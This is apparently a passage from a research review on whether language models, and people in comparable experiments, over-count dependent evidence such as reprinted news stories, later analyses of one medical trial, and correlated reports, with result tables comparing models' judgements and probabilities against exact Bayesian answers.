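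All of these participants had passed a test on how the messages arose, which included calculating some of the averages. They could therefore describe the overlap and do the arithmetic, but many still counted A's signal repeatedly. Enke and Zimmermann divide the task into noticing the problem, realising that the original signals are recoverable, and doing the calculation. Higher pay barely helped, with a median of 0.65. But the median fell to 0.00 with only two messages, and most people answered correctly when they saw both kinds of message side by side, although the arithmetic was no easier. The difficulty was therefore mostly in noticing the overlap and thinking it through.

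### Two publications from one medical trial

In Krishna and colleagues' experiment, the recognition question directed the model's attention to the shared trial, but nothing did so when the model judged the medical claim.

GPT-5.5 showed the gap in three cases, which concern an asthma drug, a group of kidney drugs, and erenumab, a drug for preventing migraine. In the erenumab case, the model reads the main report of the STRIVE trial, and the researchers can then add either a later analysis of STRIVE or the main report of a separate trial, ARISE. GPT-5.5 identified ARISE as the independent trial every time, yet it also marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration every time.

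The study covers 14 clinical cases and five models, but only five of the cases (the three original ones above and two later ones) test shared origin on its own. The others test it alongside other things or test something else, such as whether a trial studied the right kind of patient.

Besides the yes-or-no mark for independent corroboration, the model gives a verdict, such as "supported" or "mixed evidence", and several scores from 0 to 100. None of the scores is a probability that the claim is true. One rates the strength of the supporting evidence, and another rates the model's confidence in its assessment, which the prompt explicitly distinguishes from confidence that the claim is true. Krishna and colleagues use the scores only as diagnostics, because a later publication can add useful detail without being a new trial.

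The comparison is also weaker because only the recognition prompt defines independent evidence. It requires a distinct study or group of participants and excludes later analyses of the same trial. When judging the claim without that definition, GPT-5.5 may have taken "independent corroboration" to mean support from another publication. It did treat an exact repeat, or no addition, as a duplicate or as no change in all 45 requests.

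Other results fit this explanation. GPT-5.5 correctly set aside evidence about the wrong patients in all 15 requests and registered opposing evidence in all 15, and the judging prompt defines the labels for both situations. When Krishna and colleagues added a note identifying the shared trial or stating the general rule, GPT-5.5 stopped making the mistake in the kidney case. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, still made it in all five requests with either note, so a missing definition can't be its only problem.

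The two later cases tested a study-grouping instruction, which told the model to group reports by trial before judging the claim and not to count several reports from one trial as independent studies. New labels in the input also identified the trials. In the table, "over-credited" means the model marked the second report from the same trial as independent.

| Model | Recognised the independent trial (three original cases) | Over-credited (three original cases) | Over-credited (two later cases) | Over-credited with grouping (two later cases) |
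|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10/10 in each | 5/5 in each | 4/5 and 4/5 | 0/5 and 0/5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10/10 in each | 5/5 in two, one unusable | 5/5 and 5/5 | 5/5 and 5/5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5/10 in each | 5/5 in one, two unusable | 5/5 and 5/5 | 5/5 and 5/5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5/10 in each | 5/5 in one, two unusable | 0/5 and 5/5 | 0/5 and unusable |
| Ministral-3-8B | 10/10 in one, half the replies unusable in two | 5/5 in two, one unusable | Unusable and 5/5 | Unusable and 0/5 |

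The instruction worked for GPT-5.5 in both later cases and for Ministral in the one case with usable replies, but it had no effect on Qwen or Gemma. GPT-5.5 still credited the separate trial every time, so it hadn't stopped marking anything as independent. The instruction supplied the rule and the labels together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

"Unusable" replies broke the required format, for example by misquoting a passage. The researchers reversed the order of the publications halfway through, so a model that always chose the same letter would score 5 out of 10, as Gemma and Llama did.

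Across the five shared-origin cases, 18 combinations of model and case produced usable judgements without the grouping instruction. In 11 of them, the model had recognised the independent trial in every request, but it still over-credited the other report in all 11. It also over-credited the report in six of the remaining seven. The exception was Llama on early HIV treatment, where it answered the recognition question correctly half the time. These few cases give no sign that recognition makes over-crediting less likely.

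GPT-5.5 also did poorly at marking which reports were independent. Krishna and colleagues reran the later cases with the original prompt and with a version that reordered the instructions. GPT-5.5 marked the same-trial report as independent in 16 of 20 requests. It correctly marked and used the separate-trial report in 14 of 20.

Three original cases are too few to show how common the error is. A model that over-credited 37% of such trials would have about a 5% chance of over-crediting all three. The researchers also chose the cases for clear contrast, not to represent medical publishing.

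### Choices between conflicting sources

Zhang and colleagues used far more cases: 500 fictional scenarios, with the main results reported on the 300 most closely matched. In one scenario, a trusted record shows which of two cabinets held a reference binder at 10:00. Messengers then faithfully relay records of later observations, adding none of their own, and the model has to choose which cabinet the evidence better supports as the binder's location at 14:00.

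Two tests varied whether the messages came from one original record or two. The eight-version test also varied whether the sources had been reliable in the past and whether the evidence clearly identified the object in question. In the two-messenger test, two people each passed on a message, and only the number of original records changed. The main gap the paper reports concerns past reliability, so the evidence on dependence comes from comparing the results of these two tests with answers to a separate question about where the messages came from.

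The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of choices for one of the two candidates. The repetition column shows the effect of one messenger repeating the same message. A minus sign means a shift towards the other candidate.

| Model | Right about the origin of the messages | Separate origins, eight-version test | Separate origins, two-messenger test | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
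| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 70.2 | 75.0 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.4% | 55.0 | 27.0 | 17.3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 78.9% | 22.7 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 99.2% | 18.3 | 35.0 | −2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.6% | 13.7 | 34.0 | −2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 8.7 | 58.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.8% | 5.2 | 26.0 | 4.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.3% | 0.9 | 32.7 | −1.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 0.7 | 42.3 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0.4 | 20.0 | −7.0 |

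The question about origins had four options, each of which also described the quality of the evidence, so a wrong answer could reflect a mistake about quality. But a model that scored 100% must have identified the origins correctly. Four models scored 100%, and their effects in the eight-version test ranged from 0.4 to 70.2 points. The two InternVL models made many more mistakes, yet their effects fell within the range of the others. Identifying the messages' origins correctly therefore doesn't determine how much a model's choices change.

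The design left almost no room for an effect larger than the 0.7 points found for GPT-6 Sol, although this seems to be the most striking case of recognition without use. When the sources' past records changed from four correct reports out of eight to seven out of eight, GPT-6 Sol's choices moved by 94.3 points, because it chose one candidate almost every time when the records were good and the other almost every time when they were poor. The two shares were a combined 5.7 points from 0% and 100%, so separate origins could have moved the average by at most 5.7 points. The 42.3-point effect in the two-messenger test shows that the messages' origin does influence GPT-6 Sol when other evidence hasn't already settled its choice.

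The 0.4 for Qwen3.8-27B probably has a similar explanation. In a follow-up study of the Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues used the scenario's features to predict each choice, and the Brier score for Qwen3.8-27B was 0.017. Reliability, quality and origin each moved its choices by less than a point, so the low score suggests that it chose the same candidate about 98% of the time.

Separate origins should matter more when the sources are reliable. A source that is right half the time has a likelihood ratio of 1 when there are two candidates, so two such sources are worth no more than one. The effect of separate origins was 26.7 points larger with good records than with poor ones for Grok 4.3, but 37.7 points smaller for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus's estimates may have had little room to change when the sources were reliable, or Opus may have given weight to separate origins even when they added no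 evidence.

Repetition is easier to judge, because a repeated message from the same person shouldn't change the choice. It moved GPT-5.4's choices by 2.7 points and Opus's by 17.3. Attributing the repeated message to a second person moved Opus's choices another 9.7 points. The total of 27.0 points equals the effect of replacing the shared record with a separate one, although equal changes in choices don't necessarily mean equal weights. GPT-6 Sol's choices moved 23 points the other way, as if repetition made the message less convincing.

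The order of the text should also have no effect when the times of the events stay the same. Changing the order moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points, five times the effect of separate origins in the eight-version test. InternVL3.5-14B's choices moved by 39.4 points in the opposite direction. The effect was 13.8 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.2 for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.4's figure averages 1.7 points when the messages described an early event and 26.0 points when they described a late one. When a model reacts this strongly to text order, a large change in its choices is poor evidence that it carefully judged the sources.

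Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a few recognition mistakes might explain why models ignored a source's past reliability. Swapping two sources' records moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 0.67 points across all scenarios and by 0.68 points in scenarios where the model had identified the better source both times. This restriction removed only about five of 300 scenarios, so it could hardly have changed the result. InternVL3.5-8B made many more recognition mistakes, and the same restriction raised the effect from 4.7 to 13.8 points. The interval around the higher figure is wide, from 3.4 to 27.6, but it leaves open the possibility that recognition helps. Zhang and colleagues don't report the same comparison for shared origins.

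### Restating the facts and adding a rule

Zhang and colleagues then tried to change how three Qwen models used the evidence by inserting one of four texts just before the final question. The first, a control, was irrelevant material of similar length. The second restated the relevant facts in prose, including which messages shared an origin, and the third arranged the same facts in a ledger. The fourth added to the ledger an instruction to consider reliability, quality, independence and timing, and not to treat repeated reports of the same evidence as independent.

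For past reliability, restating the facts raised the effect of swapping the sources' records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B. The effect was 25.2 points with the ledger and 64.4 with the rule. In Qwen3.6-27B, it rose from 4.6 points to 13.6 with the restatement, 17.8 with the ledger and 65.0 with the rule. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, it stayed below one point throughout. So the two larger models could use reliability information that they had previously neglected, but most of the increase came only when the prompt explained how to use it.

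The result was different for shared origins. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of separate origins in the two-messenger test across all 500 scenarios.

| Model | Original prompt | Irrelevant material | Facts restated | Ledger | Ledger and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.0 | 30.0 | 14.4 | 36.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.4 | 65.6 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.6 | 42.6 | 14.8 | 25.4 | 44.8 |

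A ledger that restated the facts and spelled out which messages shared an origin still reduced the effect in all three models, by 14 to 21 points. Adding the rule to the ledger raised the effect by about 20 points. Compared with the irrelevant material, however, the ledger and rule together added 28.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 7.8 for Qwen3.5-27B and only 2.2 for Qwen3.6-27B. Much of the apparent benefit for Qwen3.6-27B may therefore come from the extra text before the question.

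The main statistical tests covered reliability and text order and corrected for the number of comparisons. The results for shared origins come from follow-up comparisons without that correction. Adding text to the prompt can also move a model closer to or further from a tie without changing how it treats dependence.

The extra text also reduced the effect of paragraph order for the two larger models. For Qwen3.5-27B, the effect fell from 41.8 points to 16.0 with the irrelevant material and 6.6 with the facts restated. But for Qwen3.5-9B, it rose from 16.7 points to 34.9 and 26.4, respectively. All three models still answered every question correctly when a trusted record settled the matter, so the additions hadn't damaged their ability to read the scenarios.

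### Two answers from two conversations

Shao and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence that recognising a cue about the sources doesn't ensure that a model uses it. But in both, models answered the recognition question in a separate conversation, so neither experiment shows a model contradicting itself in a single reply.

Random variation between conversations probably doesn't explain GPT-5.5's results in the three original medical cases. If the model had recognised the shared trial in some conversations and taken it into account, some of its 15 judgements should have been right.

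Stating the relevant fact in the same prompt tests whether the model had overlooked it. GPT-5.5 corrected its judgement when given the fact, which fits either an oversight or a different reading of "independent". Qwen3-4B still made the error. Zhang and colleagues' restated prompts also gave the Qwen models the shared origin, and it affected their choices less than before. Overlooking the fact can't be the whole explanation for these models, although none of them had stated it themselves in that conversation.

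*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) reports a similar gap between recognising a flaw in evidence and correcting for it, in this case with fabricated statistics. Six models could detect the fabrications when they examined the statistics alone, but when they made numerical estimates from several sources, their estimates were similar whether the statistics were fabricated or valid. A checklist naming the exact tests to run made the models more sceptical of all the statistics but no better at telling which were fabricated, so pointing out a problem doesn't guarantee a proportionate correction.

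Enke and Zimmermann's experiment comes closest of the human experiments to a contradiction within one conversation, because participants showed that they understood the overlap before they gave their estimates. Strittmatter and colleagues asked about dependence only afterwards, so their participants might not have considered it until then. Neither experiment with language models allows a comparable test. Krishna and colleagues asked for a short reason with each judgement but did not use these reasons in their measure of over-crediting. Zhang and colleagues asked only for a single letter, without an explanation or probability.

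## Does a note saying that reports are copies stop models counting them?

An exact copy is the simplest kind of dependent evidence to judge, because it should leave the probability unchanged. A note identifying the copies makes the task even easier, because the model doesn't have to find their shared origin.

News readers often see copies of the same report. For *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Abdelkader Metales and two co-authors searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, and their software matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. In a sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, and 27 were false matches.

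### Reprints of one wire story

The researchers' main test used 80 false claims about invented people, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima". A model's training data contains nothing about these people, so the reports in the prompt are its only evidence. Each report was a single sentence attributed to an invented newspaper. The researchers told the model to act as a careful fact-checker and answer "True" or "False", so it gave a verdict rather than a probability.

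The experiment tested four models: Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, phi4 with 14 billion, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of them is among the strongest models of 2026. Some prompts included a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The table shows the percentage of the 80 false claims that each model called true.

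| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies with the note | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Ten copies | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Ten copies with the note | 51% | 57% | 20% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

When three copies replaced one report, Llama's verdict changed from "False" to "True" on 52 claims and phi4's on 55. Neither model changed a verdict in the other direction. A note saying that the reports were copies made no significant difference to either model. With the note, Llama still called about 54 more claims true than after a single report, and phi4 about 49 more.

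The comparison with the note is the fairer test of over-counting. Without the note, the prompt shows three newspapers printing the same short sentence, "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima", which three reporters working separately could easily have written. A model that gives three such reports more weight than one may be reasonably guessing that they are independent, but the extra weight is an error once the note says they are copies.

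Gemini Flash accepted 93% of the claims after one report, so copies could raise its acceptance by at most seven percentage points. It responded to the note inconsistently, accepting 79% of the claims with three copies and 20% with ten. According to the note, three copies and ten copies both amount to one source, so the two figures should be about the same.

Gemini Pro overcorrected. It accepted 64% of the claims after one report but none after three copies with the note. With the note, it answered "False" to 90% of the claims and gave no verdict on the rest. It also accepted none of the true claims about invented people when it saw the note. The researchers didn't test one report labelled as a wire story, which would have been a more exact comparison, but that label alone would hardly justify a fall from 64% to zero.

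The answers are verdicts, so these percentages don't show how far any probability moved. The direction of the change is still informative, because a report that the model has been told is a copy shouldn't change any verdicts.

The two small models also accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Some of phi4's replies ran out of space before reaching a verdict, and the researchers counted these as not accepted. Excluding them raises phi4's acceptance rate with ten copies from 50% to 61%, still well below 90%. Prompt length doesn't explain phi4's drop either, because phi4 accepted 93% of the claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Llama accepted only 40% in that test, so length may be part of the reason for its drop.

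### Allowing the answer "Unsure"

In a second version, the models could also answer "Unsure" if the evidence wasn't enough to decide. After one report, Gemini Pro called 11% of the claims true and answered "Unsure" for the rest. With three copies, it called 59% true. For phi4, the share rose from 33% to 96%. Both models therefore treated the evidence as enough to decide more often when they saw copies.

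The forced choice had hidden most of this effect for Gemini Pro. When the model could answer only "True" or "False", its acceptance rose from 64% to 76%, but the change wasn't significant.

The forced choice also made Gemini Pro's reaction to the note look more extreme. When "Unsure" was an option, the model chose it for every claim with the note and for 89% of claims after one report. A model that counts copies correctly should respond in roughly this way. When it had to choose between "True" and "False", it apparently turned much of the same uncertainty into "True" after one report and "False" after the note.

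The answer format affected phi4 too. After one report, phi4 called 21% of the claims true when it had two options and 33% when it had three, although an extra option for uncertain cases should, if anything, have lowered that share. A stated probability would show how much the copies moved the estimate without depending on each model's thresholds for choosing between the options.

### Other statements about the sources

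The researchers varied what the prompt said about the reports, again with only "True" and "False" as answers.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies with a table of original sources | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| Three copies with a false note that they are independent | 75% | 84% | 95% | 69% |
| Three differently worded reports with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |
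| Three copies from one newspaper | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |

The table of sources listed each newspaper beside the number of the wire story it had printed, and the number was the same for every newspaper. The table contained no instruction, but it lowered acceptance more than the note did for Llama and Gemini Flash. Gemini Pro responded about equally to both, and phi4 responded to neither. A model that doesn't respond to a note may therefore still respond to the same fact in another form.

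A note falsely saying that the reports were independent had no significant effect on any model. Gemini Pro accepted 69% of the claims with this note, compared with 100% for three differently worded reports, so identical wording seems to have affected its answers more than the note did. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* describes this as an asymmetry: Gemini Pro follows notes that lower belief but ignores one that should raise it. But identical text is a reason to doubt that reports are independent, so ignoring the note was defensible.

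The note about rewrites is a harder test because differently worded reports look independent. Gemini Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%, while acceptance by Gemini Flash and phi4 barely changed. Gemini Flash had responded to the note about identical copies, so its use of a note seems to depend on whether the reports also look alike.

Llama responded most to the number of newspapers. It accepted none of the claims when one newspaper printed the same report three times, but 71% when three newspapers printed it. phi4 also responded to repetition, accepting 21% of the claims with one report and 62% with three copies from one newspaper. Copies weren't more persuasive when they came from famous news organisations. With one copy each from Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, phi4 accepted 55% of the claims and Gemini Pro 50%, perhaps because identical text from rival organisations looks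 suspicious.

Removing the copies worked better than labelling them for the two small models. In another experiment, the researchers inserted claims into real news articles. A program grouped articles with similar text or with mostly the same names and figures, and the model received only the earliest report from each group. The share of copied false claims that the model accepted fell from 57% to 9% for phi4 and from 56% to 7% for Llama. When another model had reworded the copies, phi4's share fell from 67% to 14%.

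The result for exact copies is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same text-matching program to find the copied articles. The result for reworded copies doesn't have this problem. Removing copies also made phi4 accept 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims and Llama 10 points fewer. Copies had led Llama to accept true claims as well as false ones. The program is also much weaker on ordinary journalism. Its test for reworded text recognised only 17% of pairs in which journalists had written their own articles from the same source, often adding new names and figures.

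### Repetition when sources disagree

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of repeating a claim while keeping the number of sources fixed. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about a detail of a fictional entity, such as a person's nationality. One table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user. The models answered without writing any reasoning, and the researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of asking the model to state it.

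When each source supplied one table, the models tended to favour the government's answer. When the social media user's table appeared twice under the same username, all 13 models came to favour that user's answer. The average change was 30.0 percentage points, but it should have been zero.

When two different users had identical tables, the change was only slightly larger, at 33.9 points. But when the researchers named both users above a single table, the change was 6.2 points, and the models still preferred the government. Repeating the table therefore had far more influence than adding a second user.

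*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) objects to experiments in which repetition serves as a tiebreaker between contradictory claims, and Schuster and colleagues' design is open to that criticism. A model might use repetition only because it has no other way to choose. But the shift was large for a tiebreaker, because moving a probability from 35% to 65% takes two independent reports from a source that is right 65% of the time.

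Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess the sources' credibility and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". The instruction reduced the effect of one user's repeated table more than the effect of two users' tables, as it should, but in most cases it didn't fully restore the original preferences. Unlike a note about reprints, it gave only a general rule, so the models still had to detect the repeated username.

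Training had a larger effect. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study, to keep its answer when a table appeared twice. This training and a prompt to consider credibility together reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when government and social media sources conflicted. The training examples used newspapers and named individuals, so the improvement carried over to types of source the model hadn't been trained on. But the model learned to disregard repeated tables, which wouldn't necessarily help it with a reworded report.

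Reworded copies can be more persuasive than distinct documents. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) compared the two on controversial claims, using documents that all opposed a model's initial answer, and recorded the probability of "Yes" and whether the model's yes-or-no verdict changed. With one or two documents, distinct ones were needed to change the verdict. As the number of documents grew, the influence of reworded copies increased faster than that of distinct documents. Because the claims had no agreed answer, the experiment can't show how much the distinct documents should have moved the models.

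According to Shao and colleagues, *When Repetition Becomes Evidence* (2026) found over-counting in systems where several model agents work with retrieved documents. They give no figures from the paper, so it adds little evidence about how large the over-counting is.

### Counting copies and discounting new evidence

A note about sources can cause the opposite of over-counting: a model may discount new evidence as if it were a copy. An experiment that uses only copies can't detect this error, because a lower answer after a note may be a proper discount or may reflect greater caution whenever a prompt mentions sources. The test therefore also needs prompts in which a note correctly describes the reports as independent. If a model still answers 65% to such a prompt in the standard example, it is discarding two reports' worth of evidence.

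*Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found some of this over-discounting. According to Shao and colleagues, the study asked models to combine evidence from several sources and compared the results with the exact Bayesian answer for independent sensors. A copy should have added nothing, but statements about the sources also reduced the influence of distinct documents, by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. This result measures the size of a probability shift rather than a verdict.

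The loss is small. Near 50%, a change of 0.12 in log-odds is about three percentage points, or a fifth of the weight of one report that is right 65% of the time. The same loss on each of many distinct documents would add up, and in a collection with few copies it could outweigh the benefit of the statements.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* has no condition in which a note correctly describes reports as independent, so it can't show whether Gemini Pro accepted fewer claims because it took the copying into account or because it is less likely to accept any claim that comes with a note. Gemini Pro rejected every claim in the forced-choice version, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. In Krishna and colleagues' medical experiment, the separate trial provided the necessary check, and GPT-5.5 passed it.

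Shao and colleagues designed a more precise version of this check for stated probabilities. They replaced one source's third report with either a new report, an exact copy of the source's second report, or a paraphrase of the second report. The copy and the paraphrase should have no effect on the probability, so any difference between their effects is due to wording alone. The correct effect of the new report depends on how strongly the source's reports are correlated. If all of the source's reports agree, the third adds the weight of one independent report at a correlation of 0, but only 0.176 of one at a correlation of 0.3 and 0.031 at 0.6.

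If a model gives the same answer with the new report as with the copy, it could be counting both or ignoring both. Comparing its answer with the exact posterior shows which. At a correlation of 0.3, the exact posterior in the standard example is 72% after two reports and 74.1% after a new third one. A model that answers 72% in both cases has ignored the new report, while one that answers 74.1% in both has counted the copy. Rounding can hide a gap of about two points in a single answer, so the check works best at low correlations, where a new report should make a larger difference.

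## How accurate are the probabilities when the exact answer is known?

A model's choices and verdicts can show in which direction it changed its estimate, but not whether it changed it enough. To measure this directly, Shao and colleagues asked six language models for a probability in thousands of invented cases, and a short program calculated the exact posterior for each.

They also tested a common remedy for over-counting, telling the models to count each source only once. The two most accurate models followed this instruction perfectly, but their answers got worse.

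### Two sources with three reports each

In each case, a hidden state is either 0 or 1, and the model estimates the probability that it is 1. Two independent sources each supply three reports through the two-stage process, in which a source forms a view and each report may garble it. In every case, a single report has a 65% chance of being right. The correlation between reports from one source is 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1, and the prior is 25%, 50% or 75%. There are 744 cases at each correlation, or 2,976 in all.

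The prompt includes the prior, the two-stage process, its parameters to four decimals, the reliability of a report, the correlation and the source of each report, which is all the calculation needs. In Shao and colleagues' printed example, the correlation is 0.3 and the prior is 50%. Source S-F gives three reports that the state is 1, and source S-B gives two that it is 1 and one that it is 0. To answer, the model has to work out how probable each source's reports are if the state is 1 and if it is 0. The exact posterior for this pattern of reports, which came up earlier, is 84.2%.

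The prompt therefore gave the models a full statement of the dependence, so they did not have to discover it. A wrong number means that the model failed to apply that statement.

Shao and colleagues registered their design and two main tests on 28 October 2026, before collecting the main data. Those tests do not cover the results for individual models or any of the results for the count-once instruction. The intervals for these results are not corrected for the number of comparisons, though many of the differences are far too large for a correction to matter.

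The models also differed in how much they could work out before answering. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned at a low effort setting. Claude Haiku 5.5 had its thinking mode switched off, and GPT-6 Luna had its reasoning effort set to "none". Both could still write out their working in the reply, but Luna hardly did. In a subset of 998 cases, replies averaged 443 tokens (words or parts of words) for Opus, 189 for Haiku, 159 for Sol and 18 for Luna, about the length of the required answer alone.

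The two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B, are older and have no reasoning mode. Their replies exceeded a 256-token limit in a trial run, so the researchers added a sentence telling them not to show reasoning. This makes them hard to compare with the other four.

### Answers without an instruction

The table shows how many of the 2,976 answers fell within 0.1 percentage points of the exact posterior, and the fitted weight each model gave to a source whose three reports agreed. A weight of 1 is equivalent to one independent report.

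| Model | Reasoning | Exact answers | Weight at correlation 0 | At 0.3 | At 0.6 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | – | – | 3.000 | 1.702 | 1.274 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low effort | 2,974 | 2.997 | 1.700 | 1.274 | 1.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low effort | 2,975 | 3.000 | 1.702 | 1.275 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Off | 1,114 | 3.908 | 2.640 | 2.177 | 2.914 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Off | 599 | 0.788 | 0.672 | 0.782 | 0.124 |
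| Qwen2.5-32B | None | At most 156 | 4.062 | 2.985 | 2.870 | 3.377 |
| Gemma-3-27B | None | 14 | 4.541 | 3.228 | 3.188 | 5.512 |

Opus and Sol together missed the exact answer three times. When a prompt fully specifies the dependence, these models can calculate the right probability, including the partial discounts at 0.3 and 0.6, where the reports are neither copies nor independent.

Haiku over-counted the reports at every level of correlation, and most of all at a correlation of 1, where the second and third reports from a source add nothing. There it gave the three reports together a weight of 2.914, almost as if they were independent. With a prior of 50% and both sources in agreement, that weight implies a probability of about 97%, but the correct answer is 77.5%.

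The fitted weight is an average over erratic answers. Haiku was exactly right in 418 of the 744 cases with fully redundant reports. In 330 of these cases, the two sources contradicted each other, so the correct answer was the prior. Even if Haiku got all 330 right, it also got at least 88 of the other 414 right, so it sometimes applied the full discount and sometimes missed it badly.

Luna made the opposite error and stayed too close to the prior. It repeated the prior in 1,578 of its 2,972 valid answers. For two sources with six independent reports in agreement, the exact posterior from a prior of 50% is 97.6%, but Luna's fitted weight implies about 73%. In the subset of 998 cases, Luna gave the exact answer in 198, while always repeating the prior would have given it in 276.

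The mismatch is the squared distance between a stated probability and the exact posterior. A useful benchmark for all the models is the mismatch of someone who ignores the reports and always states the prior. Based on Shao and colleagues' figures, this is 0.075 when the reports are independent and 0.031 when they are fully redundant, because redundant reports contain less information. Luna scored 0.079 and 0.029, about what it would have scored by ignoring the reports.

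Haiku made good use of independent reports, scoring 0.014. With fully redundant reports it scored 0.031, no better than if it had ignored them, because it over-counted them. Qwen and Gemma scored 0.097 and 0.084 with redundant reports, nearly three times worse than ignoring them. Gemma's fitted weight for fully redundant reports implies a probability of 99.9% when the correct probability is 77.5%.

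The first registered test was whether the models changed their weighting with the correlation in a way that general caution can't explain. The contrast D measures this, and is zero for a model that ignores the correlation and 0.428 for the exact posterior. The four commercial models averaged 0.259, with a 95% interval from 0.182 to 0.337. Most of this comes from Opus and Sol, at 0.431 each. The intervals for Haiku (0.219) and Luna (−0.043) include zero. Haiku gave agreeing sources less weight at a correlation of 0.6 than at 0.3, but it also gave less to split sources, which should have kept their full weight.

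Averages over the four models can also mislead because errors in opposite directions cancel. At a correlation of 0.3, the models' mean weight for an agreeing source was 1.679, very close to the correct 1.702, but only two of the models were right. Haiku's weight was far too high and Luna's was far too low.

### New reports and copies

A smaller experiment had 240 cases, at correlations of 0.3 and 0.6. It used the substitution described earlier, in which one source's third report is new, a copy or a paraphrase. The prompt marked each copy or paraphrase with the original report's number. Shao and colleagues report the results for the four commercial models.

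Opus and Sol again behaved correctly. The difference between their answers with the new report and with the copy was 1.00 times the exact difference, and their answers were almost the same whether the repeat was a copy or a paraphrase. Haiku also distinguished new reports from copies, but it responded too strongly to the new ones. Its difference was 1.55 times the exact difference at a correlation of 0.3 and 2.80 times at 0.6, although the excess at 0.3 could be due to chance. Luna's answers were too noisy to show any difference.

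Haiku's clearest error here was over-counting reports that were new but added little, so over-counting doesn't have to come from mistaking copies for new evidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that most of the models it tested strongly discounted exact repetition, much more than its formula for the influence of a single message predicted. An experiment that tests only exact copies can miss the harder case of new reports that add little.

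### The cost of counting each source once

The count-once instruction told the model, for each source, to "use only its earliest original report and count it once". It also told the model to treat that report as right 65% of the time and to ignore the source's other lines, which stayed in the prompt.

In the printed example, the earliest reports from S-F and S-B both give the state as 1. Starting from a prior of 50%, two such independent reports give a probability of 77.5%, so the rule gives 77.5% at any correlation. The exact posterior is 84.2% at a correlation of 0.3 and 92.2% at a correlation of 0.

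The rule discards evidence in two ways. It gives a source whose reports agree a weight of 1, but the correct weight is above 1 unless the reports are fully redundant. It also counts a source that splits two to one on the side of its first report. Such a source should count as one report for the majority side, so the rule puts it on the wrong side when the dissenting report comes first. In the example, an early dissent from S-B would have cancelled S-F's first report and left the rule's answer at 50%.

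Neither problem arises when the correlation is 1. All three reports from a source are then identical, so the first contains all the source's information and the rule gives the exact posterior. At every lower correlation the rule has some error, which Shao and colleagues could calculate before running any model. The table compares the average mismatch of several rules, and its last row gives the mismatch from ignoring all the reports as a benchmark.

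| Rule | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report as independent | 0 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Count each source's earliest report | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority view once | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Always state the prior | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.042 | 0.031 |

When the reports are independent, using only the earliest ones loses more than half of what the six reports could contribute. This method is more accurate than counting every report only when the correlation is 0.6 or 1. Counting the majority view once loses much less and also protects fully against copies. Much of the loss therefore comes from keeping the earliest report rather than from giving each source one vote.

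In the zero-correlation cases, the reports share a source label but have independent errors. A real example is the recount of a sound ballot box, where the counts' shared origin is no reason to discount them. A system that removes reports by source label alone loses the independent evidence they contain.

Removing reports with matching text can reduce accuracy just as much. In half of the cases, every report used the same sentence, such as "The state is 1." In those cases, a rule that deletes repeated sentences keeps at most one report on each side. Its mismatch when the reports are independent is then 0.069, almost as bad as ignoring all the reports. In the other half, each report was worded differently, so the rule deleted nothing.

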